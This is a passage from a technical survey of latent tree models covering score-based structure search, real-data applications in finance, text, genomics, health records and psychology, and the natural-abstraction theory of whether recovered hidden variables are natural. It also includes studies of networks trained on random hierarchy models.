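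In general, the true distribution may come from a forest, a set of separate trees left after deleting some edges of the fitted tree. The effective number of parameters is then

λ = (number of parameters of the forest) + ½ · Σ (number of ends of each deleted edge that lie in the forest)

For the star, the forest consists of three isolated variables with three variances. Each of the three deleted edges has one end in the forest and adds 0.5, so λ = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, whereas BIC counts six parameters. With 1,000 samples, the penalty should be 15.5, but BIC subtracts 20.7. BIC therefore tends to select structures with too few connections. *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) finds a similar change in the penalty for trees with discrete variables.

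The correct penalty depends on the true forest, which is unknown during the search. A modified score, the singular BIC, avoids this problem by averaging over all the smaller forests that might be true, with weights that depend on the data. Computing it involves starting from the forest with no edges, moving up to larger forests, and solving one quadratic equation for each.

Drton and colleagues tested both scores on a tree with five tips, one of which was independent of the rest. There were 34 candidate forests. With 75 samples, the singular BIC chose the true forest more often than any other. Ordinary BIC tended to choose a forest that was too small with both 75 and 125 samples. On random trees with 10 or 11 tips, the singular BIC did better in small samples and ordinary BIC was slightly ahead in very large ones. With many more variables, there are too many forests to score, so the singular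 BIC also needs a greedy search.

Parameters can be redundant even when every hidden variable has a real effect, for example when latent variables share all their parents and children. In one hierarchy from Ng and colleagues, this redundancy reduces the number of effective parameters from 46 to 44. Their procedure for counting effective parameters gives only an upper bound, but simulations of 10,000 graphs suggest that the bound is exact once the graph is simplified as in the rank methods.

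BIC does not always favour models that are too small. On the newsgroup postings, the model with the best BIC score had a single hidden variable with 16 states, and it lost much of its advantage on new postings.

### Score-based search for latent causal graphs

The same approach can work for hierarchies that are not trees. Ng and colleagues (2024) look for the graph with the fewest effective parameters among those that can reproduce the covariance matrix. They assume that every equality in the covariances comes from the graph, which is a stronger form of rank faithfulness. With unlimited data, the search then recovers the same class of hierarchies as the 2022 rank algorithm, up to the same simplifications.

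For finite samples, they replace this rule with BIC. They acknowledge that the usual justification for BIC may not apply, but BIC worked well in their simulations. On hierarchies, the F1 score for recovered edges was 0.92 with 100 samples and 0.98 with 10,000, compared with 0.57 and 0.88 for the 2022 algorithm. However, the search tries every permitted graph, which limits it to very small problems. For models in which each observed variable has one latent parent, they also give a faster version that adjusts the edges and their weights together by continuous optimisation.

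In 2025, Dong and colleagues made the search greedy. With 10 observed variables, their model class contains more than 3 × 10⁸ graphs, and with 11 it contains 2 × 10¹³. Their algorithm, Latent variable Greedy Equivalence Search (LGES), starts from the fullest graph, with one latent variable for every two observed ones and all possible connections. It then deletes edges as long as the likelihood stays within a small tolerance of its previous value:

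1. It deletes edges from latent to observed variables, which reveals the groups and removes surplus latent variables.
2. It deletes edges between groups of latent variables, which also reveals some directions.

In the four-variable example, LGES starts with two latent variables, both connected to all four observed ones. It can make 1 and 2 depend on only one of the latent variables without lowering the likelihood. Doing the same with 1 and 3 would force the block {1,3} by {2,4} to have rank 1. The true rank is 2, so the likelihood would fall and LGES would reject the deletion. The search uses the same information as a rank test but scores the fit of the whole graph.

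With unlimited data, LGES provably recovers the graph up to Markov equivalence. It does not need to count effective parameters, because deleting an edge cannot increase their number. With finite data, the tolerance replaces BIC's penalty, and a larger tolerance gives a sparser graph.

The table shows F1 scores on graphs with about 15 observed and five latent variables. RLCD is the rank method that allows observed variables to be causes, and FOFC is FindOneFactorClusters.

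| Samples | LGES | RLCD | FOFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

LGES's advantage over RLCD is largest in small samples, where individual tests are least reliable. When Dong and colleagues made the relations mildly nonlinear, LGES still scored higher with 1,000 samples (0.71 versus 0.65). All the test graphs came from the class that LGES assumes, and most edges were strong, with coefficients between −5 and 5.

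The greedy search, LGES, was nearly as accurate as exhaustive search where a comparison was possible. With seven observed variables, LGES scored 0.88 in 14 seconds, while the exhaustive search scored 0.89 in an hour and a half. With eight, LGES took 17 seconds and the exhaustive search needed over 100 hours.

The method is fast, but its model class excludes hierarchies in which some latent variables have only latent children. The exhaustive search can handle such hierarchies, but only small ones.

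### Hidden Chow–Liu trees

Some researchers fit latent trees to obtain an accurate distribution, not to discover hidden causes. A hidden Chow–Liu tree avoids the search by taking its shape from the Chow–Liu tree of the observed variables. It replaces each observed variable xⱼ in that tree with a hidden variable zⱼ and hangs xⱼ from it. All hidden variables have the same number of states, h, and the distribution is

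p(x) = Σ_z p(z_root) · ∏ p(zⱼ | parent of zⱼ) · ∏ p(xⱼ | zⱼ)

where the first product leaves out the root. These trees are a common kind of probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities. EM can train them with hundreds of variables and thousands of hidden states.

Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how much of this capacity is used after training. They trained trees on small image crops with 768 observed variables. Each hidden variable they measured separates the observed variables below it from all the others, so the mutual information between the two sides can be at most log₂ h bits, where h is the number of hidden states. With 2,048 states the limit is 11 bits, but the mutual information in the trained trees averaged only 3.62 bits, and every split was below half the limit. Doubling the number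 of states raises the limit by one bit, but it raised the learned mutual information by only 0.23 bits on average.

The images contain more dependence than this, since neural networks gave an average lower bound of 8.37 bits for the same splits. Poor training may explain part of the gap, but the images did not come from a tree, so even the best parameters might not match the dependence across every split.

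EM's result depends on its starting point. Shao and Liu prove that if all the states of a hidden variable start out identical, EM keeps them identical. Every sample gives each state the same fractional count, so the states receive the same update and never represent any dependence. In the Gaussian star, starting with all correlations at zero has the same effect.

Random starting values break the symmetry, and differences between starts appear early in training. Shao and Liu measured how sharply each image favoured particular states after two rounds through the training data, and excluded starts in which most images favoured the same few states. Among 19 starts for trees with 64 states, those with sharper preferences tended to reach a higher final likelihood (rank correlation 0.61). Using the same measure before any training, they identified the best of ten tree shapes. Choosing both the tree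 and the starting point this way improved the log-likelihood by 8.7 to 11.6 units per image, less than half a percent of its total.

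## Performance on real data

Researchers can count the edges a method got wrong on simulated data, but not on real data, because nobody knows the true hidden structure behind share prices or questionnaire answers. The data may not come from a tree at all. Studies of real data therefore rely on indirect evidence.

### Judging a structure without the true one

| Evidence | How it works | Main weakness |
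|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood | Fit the model to part of the data, then compute the probability it gives to the rest | Different structures can give almost the same probabilities |
| BIC | Fit the model to all the data and subtract a penalty for its parameters | The usual penalty can be wrong for latent variable models |
| Agreement with known categories | Compare the learned groups with industries, disease classes and so on | People drew up the categories for other purposes |
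| Stability under resampling | Draw new samples from the data, relearn the structure, and count how often each group returns | A method can make the same mistake every time |
| Interpretation | A reader looks at each group and names its hidden variable | People can find a name for almost any group |

Held-out likelihood and BIC can only rank candidate models, so the top-ranked model may still describe the data badly. Agreement with known categories is weaker evidence if the method used those categories in training. Few applications report whether the learned structure is stable, although checking this only requires running the method again.

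### Monthly stock returns

Choi and colleagues applied their methods to the monthly returns of 84 large US companies over the 216 months from 1990 to 2007. They treated the returns as Gaussian.

| Method | Hidden variables | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow–Liu tree | 0 | −13,321 | −13,547 |
| Recursive grouping | 12 | −14,042 | −14,300 |
| Chow–Liu with recursive grouping | 26 | −12,879 | −13,174 |
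| Chow–Liu with neighbour joining | 29 | −11,990 | −12,294 |
| Neighbour joining | 45 | −12,400 | −12,747 |

Chow–Liu grouping with neighbour joining had the best BIC, 1,253 higher than that of the tree with no hidden variables. Recursive grouping fitted worse than that tree even before BIC's complexity penalty. It built a different tree, and its hidden variables were evidently poorly placed.

The best tree places related companies close together. Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile are below one hidden variable, and Microsoft, Apple and IBM are below another. Two more hidden variables group commercial banks, and another has all the retail stores as its children. The algorithm used only the returns, so this pattern came from the data. However, Choi and colleagues only give examples of matching groups and don't measure agreement across all 84 companies. All the scores also come from the months used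 to fit the models, so they don't show how well the tree would predict later returns.

### One hidden variable or many?

Choi and colleagues studied 100 words in 16,242 newsgroup postings. They first fitted every model to all the postings. For a held-out test, they then split the postings at random, refitted the models to one half and tested them on the other.

| Model | Hidden variables, all postings | BIC, all postings | Log-likelihood, held-out half |
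|---|---|---|---|
| Single hidden variable | 1 | −230,925 | −116,884 |
| Neighbour joining | 74 | −232,257 | −116,011 |
| Chow–Liu with neighbour joining | 74 | −232,540 | −116,036 |
| Chow–Liu with recursive grouping | 51 | −232,738 | −116,199 |
| Harmeling and Williams's greedy method | 98 | −233,952 | −117,957 |
| Regularised Chow–Liu with recursive grouping | 26 | −235,229 | −117,652 |
| Regularised Chow–Liu with neighbour joining | 27 | −236,553 | −118,606 |
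| Chow–Liu tree | 0 | −239,677 | −120,107 |
| Recursive grouping | 30 | −240,875 | −119,181 |

A single hidden variable with 16 states had the best BIC, but three of the trees did better on new postings. The best of them, built by neighbour joining, beat the single variable by 873 in log-likelihood, or about 0.11 per posting, which makes a new posting about 11% more probable on average. The same tree makes a new posting about 66% more probable than the Chow–Liu tree does, which has no hidden variables. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having hidden variables at all, and a smaller part from having many of them.

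The two tests compare slightly different models. When fitted to half the postings, the single variable had 1,009 parameters, which corresponds to 10 states instead of 16. BIC on that half also favoured neighbour joining, at −116,908 against −117,288. With twice as many postings, the data could support a single variable with more states, and BIC favoured it over neighbour joining. The study did not test the 16-state version on new postings.

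The held-out result suggests that dependence among words is mostly local. A model with a single hidden variable assigns each posting to one of ten clusters, and that cluster must account for all 100 words. The tree fitted to the same half has 77 yes-or-no hidden variables but only 353 parameters, and it lets a posting belong to several groups at once. The result is weaker evidence for a hierarchy of broad and narrow topics, because the likelihood does not depend on the choice of root and so cannot show that one topic is broader than another.

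The most readable tree was also not the best predictor. Choi and colleagues chose to display the regularised tree with 26 hidden variables, some of which they interpret as sport, computer technology and medicine. The version fitted to half the postings predicted the other half worse than the single variable did. They argue that having few hidden variables is still desirable for fast computation or for finding a few meaningful topics.

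Like *program*, the word *win* is hard to place in a tree because it has two meanings, the Windows operating system and winning a game. Suppose the word has a correlation of 0.3 with both a computing topic and a sports topic, and the two topics have a correlation of only 0.05. If the tree attaches *win* to the computing topic, its implied correlation with the sports topic is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Making the two topics more strongly correlated would raise this figure, but it would also distort the relations between other computing and sports words.

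The study also gives some information about how stable the results are across methods and sample sizes. On the same postings, the methods found between 26 and 98 hidden variables, excluding the two models that fix the number at zero or one. When the sample was halved, recursive grouping went from 30 hidden variables to 8. Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping found 51 both times, though the equal counts don't show that the groups contained the same words.

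### Topic hierarchies from larger collections

Chen and colleagues point out that when people use a latent tree to browse a collection of texts, the hierarchy has to be useful to them as well as fit the data. Researchers usually compare hierarchical latent tree analysis with extensions of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and a document mixes several topics, so the word *win* can be common in two topics without linking them.

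*Progressive EM for Latent Tree Models and Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2015) sped up the latent tree method by estimating parameters from three or four word variables at a time. *Latent Tree Analysis* explains that four yes-or-no variables have only 16 possible combinations, however many documents there are.

The 2015 paper compared five algorithms on newsgroup postings and on papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference, using 80% of the documents for training. It scored topics by coherence, which here measures how often a topic's four leading words occur in the same documents. The faster method matched the original on vocabularies of 1,000 words and beat it on 5,000. In every case, its topics were significantly more coherent than those of the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process, the leading LDA-based method at the time, and of two other methods.

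The measure may favour latent trees because they group words that occur together. It also does not assess whether broader topics are correctly placed above narrower ones. *Latent Tree Analysis* also reports that the hierarchies were more meaningful, which is a reader's judgement.

The latent tree's likelihood can't be compared directly with those of LDA-based models, because the tree gives probabilities for which words appear, while LDA-based models give probabilities for how often they appear. *A Novel Document Generation Process for Topic Detection* (2017) learns the tree from data on which words appear, then turns it into a model of word counts so that held-out likelihoods can be compared directly.

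A hierarchy may not improve prediction even among LDA-type models. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (2007) compared a hierarchical version of LDA with ordinary LDA on texts from the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, using five-fold cross-validation. According to the paper, ordinary LDA should predict better once it has a large number of topics. As with the newsgroup trees, the more readable structure may not predict new text best.

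### Gene regulation

Biology offers a better chance to check hidden variables against independent measurements. The activity of transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on or off, is hard to measure. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (Gitter, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used Choi and colleagues' approach to look for these proteins as hidden variables. The data cover the activity of 1,035 yeast genes in 498 conditions, many of them stresses such as heat or starvation.

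The learned tree has 90 hidden variables. To identify them, Gitter and colleagues took the genes most strongly correlated with each one and compared them with separate data on which genes each transcription factor binds. After a correction for multiple tests, 51 of the 90 matched at least one factor. Those 51 variables matched only 28 different factors in total, and one factor, Fhl1, matched nine of them.

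Several matches agree with known biology, such as Hsf1 in heat shock and Gcn4 in amino acid starvation. The tree also linked Msn2 and Msn4 to osmotic stress, although the activity of their genes changed little. ARACNE, which uses a gene's activity as a measure of the protein it encodes, had only nine transcription factors in its network. The others had already dropped out because the activity of their genes varied too little. Gitter and colleagues call this comparison coarse.

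The binding data were not used to build the tree, so this is stronger evidence than names based only on reading the groups. The number of hidden variables is less independent of prior knowledge, which Gitter and colleagues used to set the threshold for merging them.

### Health records

Huang and colleagues learned disease trees from two sets of medical records, one covering 29,862 patients and 5,675 diagnoses and the other covering 1.6 million patients and 11,434 diagnoses. They compared the trees with an existing medical hierarchy using the Robinson–Foulds metric, where lower is better, and used ordinary hierarchical clustering as a baseline.

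| Records | Observed variables | Clustering | Latent tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,862 patients | 163 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 |
| 1.6 million patients | 168 | 0.0060 | 0.0059 |
| 29,862 patients | 952 | 0.0060 | 0.0011 |

The latent tree had a clear advantage only with 952 variables. The scores are hard to interpret because the metric normally counts whole changes to a tree, and these scores are small fractions. All three latent tree scores are close to 1 divided by the number of variables, so the drop to 0.0011 may partly reflect how the scores are scaled. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of hidden states and saw no significant differences between the trees. The result is therefore not sensitive to that setting, but it might differ for another sample of patients.

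Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records*, used recursive grouping on a larger scale. Their system organises 8,536 codes for diagnoses, medicines and laboratory tests from two US health systems with over 15 million patients. Each code starts as a list of numbers that combines its text description with how often it occurs within 30 days of other codes. A neural network aligns the two health systems. Further training places the codes in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits trees, and pushes the distances towards adding up along known branches. Recursive grouping builds the hierarchy from these distances.

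The table compares the result with reference hierarchies. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between two groupings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The baselines cluster other numerical representations of the codes.

| Codes | Index | Best baseline | True siblings found | Proposed siblings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.43 | 78% | 50% |
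| Medicines | 0.72 | 0.37 | 72% | 60% |
| Local laboratory codes | 0.64 | 0.52 | 44% | 87% |

Some of the agreement results from the method's design, because the training used existing hierarchies and half of a set of known code pairs, and the algorithm reuses an existing parent wherever the labels imply one. Local laboratory codes are a harder test because they have no official hierarchy, but the training pairs included some of their links to standard codes. The new hidden nodes group codes but, unlike latent variables in a statistical model, have no probability distribution over patients.

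### Body pose

Wang and Li (2013), in *Beyond Physical Connections*, applied Chow–Liu grouping to the positions of 14 body parts in the Leeds Sports dataset, which has 2,000 images of people in varied poses. The algorithm added no hidden variables, even when they included ten combined parts, such as a whole lower leg. Wang and Li concluded that a tree over observed parts was enough.

Using such a tree, Wang and Li's system located 62.8% of body parts correctly in the 1,000 test images, compared with 58.9% for an earlier tree model and 61.3% for an earlier method with hidden variables. Trained on a different set of images, it scored 65.3%, compared with 60.0% for the earlier tree model. Wang and Li also changed how the system recognises the appearance of combined parts, so the gains cannot be credited to the tree alone.

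Finding no hidden variables does not prove that none exist. Adjacent joints tend to be close together in an image, so the usual clean-up step for strong correlations could have removed real hidden variables if Wang and Li used it.

### Questionnaires and tests

Dong and colleagues tested RLCD, their rank-based method, on data from nearly 20,000 people who rated 50 personality statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Psychologists wrote ten statements for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Dong and colleagues rescaled the answers to mean 0 and variance 1, ran RLCD, and used the GIN condition to orient the remaining edges between latent variables.

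Most statements for the same trait ended up in the same group. Three latent variables match conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion, while openness is less straightforward. The graph has no latent variable for neuroticism. It also has direct edges between answers, for example from "I have a rich vocabulary" to "I use difficult words".

Dong and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile two theories of personality. In one, traits cause the answers, and in the other, feelings and habits influence one another directly. But similar wording could explain some of the edges. "I have frequent mood swings" and "I change my mood a lot" are nearly the same statement, so people's answers would agree even if neither caused the other.

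They checked the graph against the psychological literature. Relearning it from random halves of the respondents would show which edges are stable, and a factor analysis of the same answers would show what RLCD adds to a standard method.

Lee and Gu analysed data from a fraction-subtraction test, which record whether each student's answers were right or wrong. They fitted models with two, three and four latent skills, and the three-skill model had the best BIC. The estimated graph connects every pair of skills, so it places no restriction on how the three depend on one another.

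### Why results go wrong

The tree restriction causes problems outside language too. Several transcription factors can control the same gene, but a tree gives each gene only one position. One hidden variable in the yeast study is directly connected to only three genes but strongly correlated with 64. Gitter and colleagues therefore based their interpretation on overlapping sets of correlated genes instead of the tree's edges. The matches with transcription factors are evidence that the hidden variables summarize gene activity, but weaker evidence that the tree connects them correctly.

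Discretised answers, such as those in the personality data, can cause errors in rank tests, and a large sample makes the problem worse. With 20,000 respondents, the typical error of a weak correlation is about 0.007, so even slight distortions from the five-point scale can look statistically significant. The test may then reject a true low rank, and the algorithm may add edges or miss a latent variable.

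Small samples cause the opposite problem. The stock study estimates 3,486 correlations from 216 months of data, and weak correlations have a typical error of about 0.07. The yeast study has more than half a million pairs of genes but only 498 conditions, some of which are successive time points in one experiment and so not independent. Methods that score the whole structure may work better with small samples. Ng and colleagues found this in simulations with 100 samples, but their exhaustive search is far too slow for data of this size.

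### Names given afterwards

Researchers usually name a hidden variable after seeing which observed variables belong to it. The name can then seem to confirm the result, although they would have given a different group of variables a different name.

In one of Huang and colleagues' trees, prostate cancer and colon polyps share a hidden variable. A medical student on the team judged the groups, and the paper explains this one as two common cancers in men. But colon polyps are usually benign, and both conditions become more common with age, so "older men" would fit the co-occurrences just as well.

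Explanations can also be too flexible to test. Dong and colleagues suggest that neuroticism has no latent variable because the statement "I often feel blue" captures the trait completely. That would require one answer on a five-point scale to measure the trait without error. They also explain an edge from agreeableness to extraversion by saying that very agreeable people may stay in the background, and that disagreeable people may also be introverted. An edge in a linear model has a single sign, so it cannot represent both effects.

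Searching more databases makes it easier to find a known factor to match a hidden variable. In the yeast study, 39 hidden variables matched no transcription factor. Gitter and colleagues then searched the DNA near those variables' genes for shared patterns. They found patterns for 35 of the variables, and every pattern strongly resembled a known factor's binding site. Some of these matches may be real, since factors can bind different genes under stress. Running the same search on random groups of genes would show how many matches to expect by chance.

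Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write a short label for each hidden node from the codes below it. GPT-4 then judged whether the nodes below each label were valid examples of it, and between 97% and 99% passed. A high score is almost guaranteed, because GPT-4o wrote each label to cover those same codes. It could also write a broad enough label for a random group, so the score isn't evidence that the hierarchy is correct unless it is compared with scores for random groups.

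## Whether recovered latent variables are natural abstractions

A name chosen after the fact is weak evidence that a hidden variable is a real category. Research on natural abstractions suggests instead checking whether someone else who modelled the same data in their own way would have to arrive at the same variable.

In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of agents that learn about the physical world converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they mostly consist of information that stays relevant far away. The third claim rests on a theorem about worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, only information that passes almost perfectly from step to step survives over a long distance. Correlations along a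 tree fade similarly.

One argument for convergence is that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to sort images into two groups. Babies must therefore already favour a few candidate groupings. The argument does not show what those groupings have in common.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell propose an answer. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations but use different hidden variables. The agents also agree on how to divide the observations into parts. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

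- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another given the variable.
- Redundancy: each part on its own determines the variable.

For well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature roughly meets both conditions. It can be estimated from any region, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in another.

A weaker form of redundancy requires only that the variable can still be inferred after removing any one part. The bias of a die is an example, since any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate.

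If Alice's variable A is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable B that Bob could use, provided B satisfies mediation. The result also holds approximately. Write H(A | B) for the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once B is known, and I for mutual information. With two parts x₁ and x₂,

H(A | B) = I(A; x₁ | B) + H(A | B, x₁) ≤ H(A | x₂) + H(A | x₁)

The first term is at most H(A | x₂) because x₁ and x₂ are independent given B. So if each part determines A to within ε bits, B determines A to within 2ε bits. Any failure of mediation in Bob's model adds to this bound.

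The guarantee fails without redundancy. Bob could use x₁ as his hidden variable, since x₁ and x₂ are independent once x₁ is known. A is then a function of B only if x₁ determines A, and the same argument applies to x₂. With three or more parts, Bob could use all but one of them as his hidden variable, so the guarantee requires at least the weaker form of redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example has two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Given the bias, the batches are exactly independent. Either batch predicts which side came up more often in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that, given the bias, at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about the majority side. Neither the bias nor the majority side is a perfect natural latent, because no finite batch determines the bias exactly and the batches are not independent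 given the majority side.

### Mediation without redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to latent trees, so the calculations for trees here are derived from their definitions.

In a correct latent tree, a hidden variable always mediates between the branches around it. In the four-variable example with inner edge 0.5, the branches around h1 are 1, 2 and the pair {3, 4}, which counts as one part because 3 and 4 remain dependent given h1.

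Redundancy does not follow. Let V be the variance of h1 that remains after seeing the data. Before any data it is 1, and afterwards

1/V = 1 + Σ ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

The sum runs over the branches, and ρ is the highest correlation between h1 and any weighted sum of the observed variables in a branch. The three branches contribute 1.78, 0.96 and 0.26, so 1/V is 4.00 and V is 0.25. The data therefore provide ½ log₂(1/V) = 1.00 bit about h1.

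| Branch | Variance left by this branch alone | Bits from this branch alone | Bits lost by dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Variable 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Variables 3 and 4 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Variables 3 and 4 alone leave most of the hidden variable's variance unexplained, so the strict form of redundancy fails. The weaker form also does badly, since dropping variable 1 loses 42% of the information. The other hidden variable, h2, depends even more on a single observed variable, since dropping variable 3 loses 0.88 of the 1.30 bits that the data provide about h2. Both hidden variables are still identifiable.

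More children make a hidden variable more redundant. With 20 children, each correlated 0.8 with the hidden variable, V falls to 0.027 and dropping one child loses only 0.04 bits. But a small loss alone doesn't show redundancy. If the correlations are 0.3, dropping one of the 20 children loses just 0.02 bits, but V is 0.34 because the children carry little information about the hidden variable.

Even many noisy children never determine a Gaussian variable h exactly. If each child has correlation 0.8 with h, the averages of two separate groups of ten children will disagree about 10% of the time even on whether h is above or below average. Reducing h to above or below average also breaks mediation, since the children still correlate at 0.39 among cases where h is above average.

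A yes-or-no hidden variable fits the definition more easily. In the earlier example, a hidden topic covers 20% of postings, and each word appears with probability 0.6 in postings on the topic and 0.1 in the rest. Uncertainty about the topic starts at 0.72 bits and falls on average to 0.57 after observing one word, 0.37 after three and 0.09 after ten. If 20 such words are split into two groups of ten, each group nearly determines the topic, and any other variable that makes the groups independent must leave at most 0.18 bits of uncertainty about it.

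Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for the die, where they treat 1,000 rolls as two sets of 500. Real topics can be much less redundant at the level of single words. In the newsgroup tree, the word *space* reduces uncertainty about the NASA group only from 0.29 to 0.21 bits.

### Higher levels of the tree

A variable near the top of a deep tree has many observed descendants, but each is far away. Suppose every hidden variable has c children and every edge has correlation r. Let q be the squared correlation between a hidden variable and its best estimate from the tips below it. Each branch then has ρ² = r²q, where q is the value one level down. In a very deep tree, q settles to a constant, and solving the formula for V gives

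V = (1 − r²) / ( (c − 1) · r² )

This holds above the threshold for estimating distant ancestors, c·r² = 1. Below it, V tends to 1.

| Children per node | V at the root, r = 0.5 | V at the root, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

With two children per node and r = 0.8, even an unlimited number of tips provides only 0.42 bits about the root, and removing half of the tree loses 0.18 bits. Given enough samples, a method may still place such a variable correctly in the tree, even though no single case reveals its value. But with 20 strongly linked children per node, the root of a very deep tree is almost as redundant as a variable directly above 20 observed ones. Whether broad abstractions are natural in this sense therefore depends more on the number and strength of branches at each level than on depth.

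### The nesting conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern one hidden variable and one division of the data, so they do not imply that natural latents nest. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a research proposal from September 2025, conjectures that they do, suggesting that shared pieces of information "form a natural hierarchy/partial ordering". It sketches an algorithm but says only that the structure "vaguely feels like the right 'skeleton' of an abstraction hierarchy".

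The algorithm takes every subset of the observed variables and extracts the piece of information that all its members share. It then removes from each piece anything that a larger subset also shares, deletes empty pieces, and places pieces shared by larger subsets above those shared by smaller ones. In a toy store's product list, the top piece might describe products in general, with pieces for toys and then toy cars below it. Each piece is a natural latent for the objects directly below it, given the other pieces above those objects.

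The proposal describes its procedure as intractable, and 30 observed variables have more than a billion subsets. There are also no agreed definitions of the information to extract. Some information is available only from a combination of variables. For example, two random bits together determine whether they match, but neither bit does so alone. Adding a variable for the match uses three bits to describe two bits of data, and the proposal has no settled way to avoid this double counting.

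In this kind of nesting, the narrower variable determines the broader one, since every toy car is a toy. Two variables related this way in a Gaussian latent tree would have a correlation of 1, and the minimality conditions would merge them. Categorical variables would also be merged if both had the same number of states. Strict nesting therefore requires narrower variables to have more states than broader ones, but most identifiability theory for trees assumes equal numbers. A tree recovered under that assumption can at best approximate the proposed hierarchy.

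### Trees as a test

Latent trees still make the hypothesis measurable. A fitted tree specifies its hidden variables and the parts they separate, so an analyst can calculate how much information each part carries about each variable without having to interpret it. Another agent could model the same data correctly without a hidden variable that fails even the weaker form of redundancy. If the variable passes, the theorem limits how far another agent's variable can differ from it.

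Overlapping categories are a problem for this test. The 2025 proposal gives the example of six people in a city, where three work for one company, three belong to a political movement, and one of them does both. A tree cannot place that person directly below both groups, but the proposed partial order can. If an analyst fits a tree to such data, mediation holds in the fitted model but not in the data, so the bound must include this error.

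Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation also allows overlap. *Condensation*, an essay on the theory, compares hidden variables to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook carries tags for the questions it helps answer, so a notebook on differential equations would carry tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. A clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Eisenstat proved that different ways of organising the notebooks use nearly equivalent variables if they all come close to this minimum.

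Ordinary latent trees can require far more bits than that minimum. For a single question, the minimum is the entropy of its answer, and a tree reaches it only if the answer determines every hidden variable fetched for it, which again amounts to strict redundancy. In the topic example, a word has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but describing the topic and then the word takes 0.72 + 0.57 = 1.29 bits. Eisenstat's guarantee therefore has the same problem with noisy observations as Wentworth and Lorell's.

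The choice of observed variables matters just as much. *Condensation* points out that "factoring our observations into variables is already putting a conceptual frame on them." A questionnaire with 20 paraphrases of one statement would produce a highly redundant hidden variable, but only because its author wrote the paraphrases. The redundancy would not be evidence of a natural category in people.

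The hidden variables recovered from physical measurements can also depend on where the measurements are taken. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, describes a house that transmits *The Simpsons* in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another. Wentworth agrees that different directions can give different abstractions, each belonging to its own region. A tree learned from receivers on one side would miss the other signal. A stronger test than calculating redundancy within one set of measurements would be to learn trees from separately chosen sets on the same cases and check whether their hidden variables predict one another.

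In *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of the research programme, Jenner, Lang and Chan separate the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically. Recovering redundant hidden variables from a dataset with a tree model would show that candidate abstractions exist, but evidence that minds use them has to come from studying minds or trained systems. Wentworth acknowledged in the interview that the mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge.

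### Networks trained on data from a known tree

Researchers can study convergence by generating data from a known hierarchy and examining what trained networks represent. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, the tree-shaped grammar described earlier. Its root is a class label, which expands into a group of symbols. Each symbol then expands in turn, and the network sees only the string produced after L rounds. Every label or symbol has b possible expansions, called synonyms, which the researchers assign at random when they create the task. No two symbols at the same level share an expansion, so the full string determines every hidden symbol.

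They trained networks to predict the class. Deep networks succeeded once the number of training examples reached about

(number of classes) · bᴸ

where success meant an error below a tenth of that of random guessing. With three rounds, groups of two, and eight classes, symbols and expansions, this is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible strings. Two-layer networks, tested on smaller hierarchies, needed a number proportional to all the possible strings.

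To see what the deep networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and measured the change in each layer's activity. They divided that change by the change from switching to an unrelated string. A ratio near zero means the layer's activity barely depends on which synonym appears but still differs between unrelated strings. In the three-round task, the second layer became insensitive to synonyms at the lowest level, the third layer to those one level up, and so on. This insensitivity appeared at the same number of training examples as accurate classification did.

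The networks relied on correlations between groups of symbols and classes. When the researchers chose the expansions so that no single group carried information about the class, deep networks stayed close to random guessing in some tasks, even when trained on over 90% of all strings. The presence of a hierarchy in the data was therefore not enough for a network to learn that hierarchy. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) addresses when deep networks can provably exploit this structure, and notes that without suitable conditions, hierarchical functions can be hard even for deep networks.

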